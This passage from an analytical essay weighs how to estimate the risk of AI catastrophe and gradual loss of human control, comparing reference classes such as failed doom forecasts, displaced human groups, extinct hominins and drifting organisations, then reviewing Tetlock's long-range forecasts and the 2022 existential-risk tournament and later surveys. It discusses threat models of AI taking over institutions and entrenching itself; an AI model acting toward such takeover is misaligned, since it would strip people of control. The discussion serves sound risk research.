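Martin's class has the most cases, but nobody keeps an official list, and 20 is only a guess at how many he could assemble. If he kept only forecasts based on an explicit model, he might have five, and the rule would give 14%. If he added 180 religious prophecies to the 20, it would give 0.5%. To reach his 2%, he would need 48 failed forecasts and no correct ones. The cases share a style of argument but involve different dangers, so a failed forecast of famine is some evidence about how well clever people predict collapse, but almost none about whether a ministry could take its decisions back from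 an AI system.

The five technologies are agriculture, writing, iron, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. They come from *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay that draws gloomier lessons from them than most people do. Economists with looser definitions list about two dozen, which would lower the figure to 4%. But none of these technologies could have governed people, so the count of zero was more or less guaranteed. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that brain power took over when machines replaced muscle power, and raises the question of what role people's brain power will have once machines replace it too.

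Ruth's reference class is the aristocrats, kings and Indigenous peoples she has already cited. If somebody found three comparable groups that kept their influence, her estimate would fall from 80% to 50%. In all her cases, power passed to other people, and many members of the losing group could eventually join the winners, as an earl's son could by going into banking. Horses may be a closer match for people in an automated economy, because they couldn't join the machines that replaced them. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, though horses never had any political power to lose.

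The three human species are the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. All three died out, though researchers still argue about how far *Homo sapiens* was to blame. Adding chimpanzees and gorillas, which survive but do not control their forests, would give 86% for loss of control and 57% for extinction. If we count each arrival of a more capable species, instead of each species that suffered from it, there has been only one case. The comparison with AI is weakest at the beginning, because people design AI systems, test them before release and own the power stations they run on, while Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*.

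Someone who can't choose among the four classes could take a weighted average of their estimates. If the first two classes get 45% of the weight each and the last two get 5% each, the average is about 16%, and nearly half of that comes from the last two. Martin therefore has to rule out the gloomier classes almost completely, not just prefer his own.

### The case against using any of them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the whole table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

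Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for the business. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Tetlock has written that a Greek exit from the euro, unprecedented in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. In their view, animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

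That argument is persuasive for extinction but slightly overstated for gradual loss of control. New rulers have taken over states and whole classes have lost their influence, so part of Ruth's scenario has happened before, though without machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate successful deduction with a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can because he knows the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts, and has worked out the rest of the man's behaviour. Asteroid risk is a real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing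 it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions tenuous and add that the result doesn't address loss of control. The five-premise argument for permanent disempowerment is similarly weak because its result depends so heavily on one disputed premise.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another with money at stake. The range hasn't obviously narrowed since. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the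 next decade above 10%. Officials also disagree about what such figures mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% as techno-optimistic.

A good track record wouldn't settle whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the rival is worse under logarithmic scoring, and about a trillion under the Brier score. This is a strong objection to using track records to choose between 1% and one in a million, but a weaker one when the errors are larger. By the same formula, it would take roughly ten thousand forecasts under logarithmic scoring to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. That is still a lot of forecasts, and skill at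 predicting elections might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive and leave them out of their essay, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom.

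### Decisions without a number

The best reply is that inaction relies on a hidden judgement of probability, just as Tetlock and his colleagues said precaution does. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost a country $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that it values at $100 trillion. The restriction is worth the money if the risk is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official has written down a figure.

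Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies shouldn't have to help on balance if the risk is high. These are fair questions. "Negligible" and "probably increase" are also judgements of probability, and they have no better reference class to support them than Hubinger's 10% does.

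*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes a similar habit among machine-learning researchers. Its author thinks most of them don't firmly believe AI will go well, but assume it will by default and wait for overwhelming evidence to the contrary. If Martin's 2% is that kind of default, he should defend it as he would any other estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is about legitimacy. They hold that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to justify a law to the people it burdens. A company that has to stop releasing its models openly could reasonably ask for more justification than a survey average. This is a respectable principle for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 20%, a government following this principle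 would wait for proof that might come too late.

Another reader raised a problem that the reply doesn't solve. The risk from an asteroid is easy to define without human action, because the asteroid will come whether or not anybody builds a rocket to deflect it. AI has no such baseline. People have to build it before there is any risk, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Forecasters can still give separate figures for separate responses, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here, but neither Ruth nor Martin has given such figures.

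### Electricity, the internet and the plough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past technologies can't supply a probability, but think they can still be a guide. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and deciding to adopt them, and they expect the economic effects to take decades because each stage can only move so fast. They expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

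They give no probabilities, but say that they are describing the median outcome. If they are right about the median, AI will be more disruptive than they describe in up to half of possible futures, and they don't say what share of those futures is catastrophic. So someone could accept their account as the most likely one and still side with Ines.

Critics object to the comparison for several reasons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that the resulting systems would make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. If so, electricity is a poor guide, because dynamos didn't design their successors. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones, which fits Ruth's case better. It also objects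 to comparing the spread of AI with that of the personal computer, and instead proposes social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years rather than decades. So people who agree to compare AI with past technologies still have to settle which ones to use.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison and describes how earlier transformations affected the people who lived through them. Agriculture produced more food, but the essay estimates that it also brought about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, while the rich and powerful gained from larger populations and the wars these made possible. Industrialisation brought crowded towns, pollution and disease, and death rates in Britain rose in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children. The essay estimates that this harmful phase lasted closer to a hundred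 years. In both cases the long-run gains were enormous, but most of the people harmed did not live to see them.

Vaccines, sanitation and washing machines helped people almost at once. According to the essay, this is because they helped directly, whereas technologies that change production and coordination tend to benefit the powerful first. AI seems to belong mainly to the second group, though it could also help directly, for instance through medicine.

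The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The essay starts with agriculture and industry, then uses ChatGPT's answers to a prompt asking for the five largest transformations and whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected. The essay acknowledges that this was a leading question. Commenters objected that large cities had been deadly since Roman times, that child labour was much older than factories, and that electricity and telephones had spread fairly smoothly. The essay also notes that the bad phase shrank from ten thousand years to a hundred and suggests that AI might bring one terrible year, but this extrapolates from only two cases. Its forecast is modest, with odds of 2 to 1 that, if superintelligence has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for part of the time before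 then.

Both bad phases in the essay ended, so it doesn't show that people will permanently lose control, but it does make the second row of the table less comforting. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and a farmer's great-grandchildren had no practical way to return to foraging once there were too many people to live on wild food. If people lost control to AI for ten thousand years, a forecaster in 2100 would surely record the loss as permanent.

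### Hanson's comparison with firms and governments

In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson compares the control of advanced AI with a class that isn't in the table, people's past efforts to control physical devices and social organisations. He imagines a mostly peaceful future in which software does nearly all jobs but no single system suddenly becomes far more capable than the rest. That is close to the world Ruth fears, and Hanson thinks people would manage it reasonably well.

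Hanson argues that most software would do narrow jobs, where the main dangers are that it does the job badly or that an enemy takes it over. The harder cases are broad tasks such as management, investment, law and government. He compares these with organisations, from clans and guilds to firms and government agencies. He grants that organisations drift, and that an agency can look useful while it works mainly to "entrench and perpetuate" itself. But the people who suffer are mostly its founders and participants, so they have a reason to fix it. Similarly, customers who let AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors in a firm that AI runs may lose their money. These losses are local, though Hanson concedes that "local" has been getting larger as the world has become more connected.

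Hanson adds that drift usually makes an organisation more expensive without making it useless. Economists call the extra expense an agency cost, which is what people lose because those acting for them don't fully share their aims. Large organisations waste more and support more comfortable jobs for people who do little, yet their customers still get more for their money than they used to. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he rejects the idea that cleverer agents make the problem worse, saying that research on agency has not found this.

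An advantage of Hanson's class is that organisations, unlike ploughs and dynamos, make decisions for people. But he doesn't count cases or say how often people regained control of an organisation that had drifted, so strictly speaking he offers an analogy rather than an outside view. There are also many organisations that outsiders could not reform, such as one-party states that lasted for decades. And organisations have so far consisted of people, who can leak documents, strike or refuse an order. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that dependence on people keeps institutions tolerable, agency costs may have stayed modest because of that dependence, which AI would remove.

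Hanson's timeline looks much less plausible now than when he proposed it. In 2017 he thought this kind of AI was several centuries away, and in 2019 at least a century away, so he concluded that it was too early to do much about controlling it. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. Scott Alexander now puts only a 25% chance on AGI arriving after 2045. A shorter timeline would weaken Hanson's advice to wait, but not the part of his argument about organisations.

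Hanson's expectation that people will learn from experience could also fail if change is too fast. He estimated that an economy run by AI might double every month, which means it would grow about 4,000-fold in the year a parliament might need to pass a law. He expects software to help design the controls, and advises people who can't keep up to find allies who can. That might work, but people who depend on faster allies have already lost much of their control.

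### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Martin might reply that, whichever class they use, humanity is still here and still in charge. One difficulty is survivorship bias, which arises when only the survivors of a process are around to describe it. Imagine 1,024 planets on which civilisation has a 50% chance of dying out each century. After ten centuries, about one civilisation will be left. Its historians will find no extinctions in their planet's past, just as they would if it had never been in danger.

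Hanson applies this reasoning to the night sky in *Our Future*, a collection of his blog posts. His model implies that fast-expanding alien civilisations already control a large part of the universe, yet astronomers see none. Part of his explanation is that if one had started near enough and early enough, it would have taken over this region before humans could appear. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore be somewhere these civilisations have not reached.

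A record without catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker. A prisoner who survives a firing squad may reasonably suspect that the guns held blanks, even though he could never have observed his own death. Similarly, long survival might still be some evidence that the danger was low.

Survivorship bias matters much less for gradual loss of control, because most versions of it would leave witnesses. Only 4 points of Ruth's 50% are for extinction, and the other 46 are for outcomes that would leave people alive to describe them. She can't use missing witnesses to explain why history contains no example of people losing control to machines. The obvious explanation is that no earlier machine was capable of taking over. Critch's 50% is entirely for extinction, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence against it.

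Smaller collapses left witnesses too. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, and the last written record of them is of a wedding in 1408, but people elsewhere survived and wondered what had happened to them. Historians also know a good deal about the end of Roman rule in western Europe and the abandonment of many Maya cities. These cases create a different problem for Martin, because his list starts from predictions and so leaves out even severe collapses that nobody predicted.

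### Choosing a class before counting

A reference class is more convincing if its cases share a mechanism with the one in question. Past predictions of doom are a weak reference class by this standard, because they have little in common beyond the people making them. Displaced groups are a stronger one, because Ruth's argument is that people lose influence when others stop needing them. But judging whether two cases share a mechanism requires some account of how each one works, so an outside view of AI will always include some inside-view reasoning.

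The number of past cases also matters, and closer comparisons usually leave fewer of them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, separate the problem of finding one individual's probability from that of making predictions about many individuals at once. Large numbers make the second problem easier, but statistics can't solve the first. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its method works overall, but a forecaster can't do the same with only one civilisation.

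It would also help if people chose the class before they knew the results. Ruth and Martin could agree on a rule, for example that a case is any group in a given set of countries whose share of national income fell by half within fifty years between 1700 and 1950. Somebody who knew nothing of their dispute could then find the cases and record which groups still had political influence half a century later. Twenty groups might be enough. At least 13 of the 20 would have lost influence about 97% of the time if the true rate of loss were 80%, but only about 2% of the time if it were 40%.

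Martin would find it hard to keep treating his list of failed predictions as the only outside view if the result were near 80%, and Ruth would lose her best historical argument if it were near 40%. In either case, they would still disagree about whether losing influence to machines is like losing it to other people, which can't be settled by counting human groups.

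## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Martin could also argue for a low figure from forecasters' track record, without choosing a class of past events. If forecasters usually overestimate the chance of large changes decades ahead, Ruth should lower her 50% even if nobody can find a flaw in her argument. Martin's list of failed predictions can't establish this, because it consists of predictions that became famous, and hardly anyone remembers the people who said at the time that nothing much would happen. He needs a study in which researchers asked many people the same questions, recorded their probabilities and waited to see what happened.

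### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts had been, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to learn much from the studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge right or wrong. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in operation between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this forecast, but the decade in which it did so depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. But forecasters could also be precise. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by the same year. Both were slightly high. The true figures were about 6.1 billion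 and 370 parts per million.

Even precise forecasts are hard to judge if the forecaster didn't say how confident she was, and most of the forecasters Muehlhauser looked at had not. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she gave each prediction a 50% chance, and badly if she gave each one 90%. Forecasters can also easily build a good record by predicting only what everyone expects. Few had much reason to try hard, because the organisers of even the best-known studies apparently never went back to check the forecasts. U Thant's warning that the world had perhaps ten years to act has nearly all of these faults.

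Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's early research came closest to avoiding these problems, but at the time Tetlock had published no results for 25-year forecasts.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about a similar list and about 40 possible border changes through war, negotiation or secession. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers against the world as it stood in 2022. They had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, since a well-informed person in 1988 might have known which governments were working on a bomb, while nobody can name the American president 25 years ahead.

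Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions ended in a change, as did 9 of the 40 border questions. The five nuclear changes came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and count twice. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

| Results over 25 years | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that ended in a change | 12% | 23% |
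| Average forecast, compared with that share | 6 points too high | 3 points too low |
| Experts' average forecast where a change happened | 72% | 37% |
| Non-experts' average forecast where a change happened | 52% | 41% |
| Experts' average forecast where none happened | 9% | 14% |
| Non-experts' average forecast where none happened | 13% | 14% |
| Experts' Brier score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
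| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for giving every case the true average rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Both groups beat the last row, which is impressive because that row uses the true average rate, and nobody could have known that rate in advance. But only the proliferation experts beat the non-experts. They gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a probability of more than 70% each, while the non-experts gave each of them little more than 50%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon nine years later.

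In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss why experts had an advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. They cite the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Building a bomb requires certain technology, money and motives, and an expert can check for each, whereas borders change for many local reasons. If someone had picked one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the experts' 25-year forecasts would have given the first country the higher probability of going nuclear about 97% of the time. The equivalent figure for border changes was roughly 75%.

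Gradual loss of control looks more like a border change in this respect. It could come about through markets, elections, armies or culture, and nobody has a list of what it requires. Ruth has read far more about it than most people, but that may not give her the advantage that a proliferation expert had.

### Too high or too low?

Martin would expect forecasts of dramatic change to be too high. The forecasts about nuclear weapons were, and so was an older projection by President Kennedy, who said in 1963 that there might be 25 or more nuclear states. By 2023 there were nine. Part of that gap may be due to treaties and sanctions that such fears encouraged, which would fit Schubert's argument about warnings. The border forecasts were too low, even though secession and invasion are about as dramatic as the spread of nuclear weapons.

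Both errors are small, and slightly different events would have nearly removed them. The experts gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and the non-experts gave it 46%. Iran was on both lists, so if it had openly tested a weapon in time, the share of nuclear questions that ended in a change would have risen from 12% to 17%, and the forecasts would have been about one point too high instead of six. Each border question is worth 2.5 points, so the forecasters' error on borders amounts to roughly one question. Tetlock and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the border error is statistically significant over 25 years. Their text treats it as not significant, but their range for it, from one to five points too low, excludes zero.

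The answer scale adds to the doubt. People could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock told them to answer zero if their estimate was closer to zero than to 10%. Zeros made up 65% of all the answers. If those zeros stood for 3% on average, people's real estimates were about two points higher than the recorded ones. Across all three horizons, the recorded forecasts were two points too high on nuclear weapons and two points too low on borders. Without the rounding, the first error could therefore double and the second disappear. (Estimates of 6% or 7% that people rounded up to 10% would offset some of this.)

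The samples were small as well. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as proliferation experts, and the 34 forecasters in 1997 included 11 proliferation experts and nine border experts. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose the countries, leaving out places such as Iceland and Fiji that nobody expected to build a bomb. If they had included these, nearly everyone would have answered zero and been right, and the average error would have shrunk without anybody forecasting better.

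One result counts against a common form of Martin's argument. Across both subjects and all three horizons, people gave a slow, serious change more than a 50% chance 374 times, and about 70% of those forecasts came true. The forecasts are not independent, since many concern the same few countries, but their record is still much better than that of *The Population Bomb*. The most likely reason is that Tetlock asked people for probabilities about named countries in private, so they had no audience to impress.

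### Longer horizons and nuclear war

People raised their estimates as the horizon lengthened, by an average of four percentage points between five and ten years and another eight between ten and 25, which was probably too little. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a change within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give about 41% for 25 years. Most people whose five-year estimates were 10% or more gave lower 25-year estimates than a constant risk implies, and the proliferation experts came closest to it.

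Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to their first answer. If so, a long-range forecast extrapolated from a short-range one may be too low, which is some reason to raise it, but only if the first figure was sound. Someone who starts too high and adjusts too little can end up near the truth by accident. The danger may also change over time, in which case the rule gives the wrong answer.

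In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Of all his questions, this one is closest to the dispute over AI, because it concerns a disaster that people had feared for decades and that had not happened since 1945.

| Chance of nuclear use within | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
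| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the 25 years to 2022, so the experts have the better score so far. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also did better than people who thought it fragile. Both results rest on a single outcome, so they don't prove that the worriers exaggerated, though Martin might think they do. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear use in that period. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war in the first ten years would have left the experts with worse scores than everyone else.

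The experts' record doesn't help with the longer periods either, because the two groups gave almost the same answers over 50 and 100 years. Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the general decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curves, shortly after 50 years, forecasts of border changes become no better than giving every event a 50% probability, while forecasts of proliferation stay useful for longer. They fitted those curves to only three time horizons, so the curves provide only limited support for a forecast for 2100.

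### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt to estimate the risk of disasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts make forecasts, write out their reasons and try to persuade one another. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. The experts also gave a higher estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, 20% compared with the superforecasters' 9%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

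Most of Ruth's 50% is the chance of a permanent loss of control that people survive. Neither AI figure includes that outcome, because the tournament's definition leaves it out. She puts the chance of AI killing more than half of humanity at 10%, which wouldn't have stood out among the AI experts' estimates.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they asked each person to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. They call this reciprocal scoring. People who scored well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group gave a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

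This is evidence for a lower figure if people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting the world. There is some sign of such a link over short periods, but nobody has tested it over decades. Five people is also a very small sample, and superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years talking to each other.

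Differing views about how soon powerful AI would arrive seem to explain only a little of the gap between the two sides. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate had been about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

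The two groups agreed more about what to do. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave the largest share to AI, even though one group thought extinction very unlikely.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest why neither side persuaded the other. The people most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

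This is perhaps the best evidence for Martin's suspicion, but it has an innocent explanation. Somebody who expects AI to become dangerous only when it can do most human work should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics were equally safe from embarrassment, because someone who gave 0.1% for 2100 won't have to defend it any time soon.

### The accuracy check of 2025

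By the middle of 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

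| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four events had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen. But they were related, since better language models helped with every one. If a single advance had produced all four, the probability would be 2.3%, the same as for the least expected one. The superforecasters would still have been far off, but they would have made something closer to one mistake than four.

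The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who assumed that new technology arrives later than people hope would therefore have done better on climate technology but even worse on AI.

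However, the individual forecasters failed to beat either a program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such programs. This gives Martin a modest reason to start from "no change" when a question resembles those, and Ruth a modest reason to start from the trend, which has been steep in AI.

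The institute found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run fears about AI. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose fears to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same views on AI risk as the least accurate quarter, and the correlations were all close to zero. So few questions had been settled that the analysis could easily have missed a weak link. More will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%.

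The missed AI forecasts don't necessarily mean that the same people underestimated the danger. The superforecasters' answers about AGI suggest how much their estimates of the danger would have changed if they had expected faster progress. Even when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Someone who thinks that is too low has to argue about what AI would do after it arrived, and a correct forecast about a mathematics competition is little evidence about that.

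### An attempt to find the crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's smaller exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned experts and the sceptics began about 20 percentage points apart. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither side's estimates changed much during the exercise, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

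That is discouraging, though it may be an accurate description of the evidence. The sceptics already put the chance of bad outcomes from AI over 1,000 years at 30%, so part of the dispute is about how soon they would happen. A few years of news can show how fast AI systems are improving, but not how societies will respond after living with them for several decades, which is what most of Ruth's disagreement with Martin is about. A journal version appeared in 2025, with "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its title.

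### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys several hundred AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

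The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century. Their median estimate of the chance that it does is 80%, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or about 40%, rather than 50%. Combining medians like this gives only a rough estimate.

The panel raised its forecast of AI's impact by 2040 between 2025 and 2026. In both years, members rated the likely impact on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

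AI has repeatedly advanced sooner than forecasters expected. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the spring survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

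Forecasters have revised their AGI timelines in both directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), the well-known forecasters it follows generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Forecasts shouldn't be expected to always move earlier, because forecasters who know which way they will move next should already have moved.

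Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest risk estimates, from a survey in May and June. The survey used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, but respondents gave estimates assuming either slow or rapid progress in AI by 2030. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

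| Who and when | Assumption | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | Slow progress by 2030 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |

The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a lower figure assuming rapid progress than the AI experts of 2022 gave without assuming any pace of progress. The institute surveyed different people each time, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Each of the new figures assumes a particular pace of progress, so an overall estimate has to combine them. Someone who thought rapid progress 30% likely, and treated every other case as slow, would arrive at 4.4% overall.

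The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some participants thought that such disasters would frighten governments into acting before a much larger one could happen. Schubert makes the same argument, which works best for dangers with obvious early signs.

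The question most relevant to drift was about democracy. Among the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two more will be authoritarian by 2040. People would then have lost much of their political influence, though to other people and perhaps not permanently. Experts who see only a single-digit percentage chance of mass death can still expect serious trouble with institutions.

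Other skilled forecasters have given higher figures for a related question. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided that weaker AI didn't cause a catastrophe first. That is about 12 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but the definitions probably don't explain all of it.

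### Whether to correct a forecast up or down

This record doesn't justify a general correction in either direction. If Ruth still wanted to correct her estimate using the 25-year study, she might cut it by a third, from 50% to 33%, because the nuclear forecasts averaged about 18% when the true share was 12%. If she used the border forecasts instead, she would raise it to about 58%. The same corrections would move Martin's 2% to 1.3% or 2.3%. Neither study shows a bias nearly large enough to turn Ruth's figure into Martin's.

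Moving towards other people's estimates has better support. In the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and in Tetlock's older data averaging helped most over 25 years. Ruth and Martin should both take that seriously, because each is only one person. But the large panels have asked about deaths, AGI and elections, not about a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so Ruth has no median to move towards.

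They can also correct their estimates one step at a time. Ruth reached 50% by giving each of four steps a probability of about 84%, and Martin could reach 2% by giving each 38%. The first step is the arrival this century of AI that can do nearly all work more cheaply than people. The panel's 80% is for something easier, since its AGI need not do physical work and may cost more than a person. If both used the 80% for that step anyway, Ruth's total would fall to 47% and Martin's would more than double, to 4.4%.

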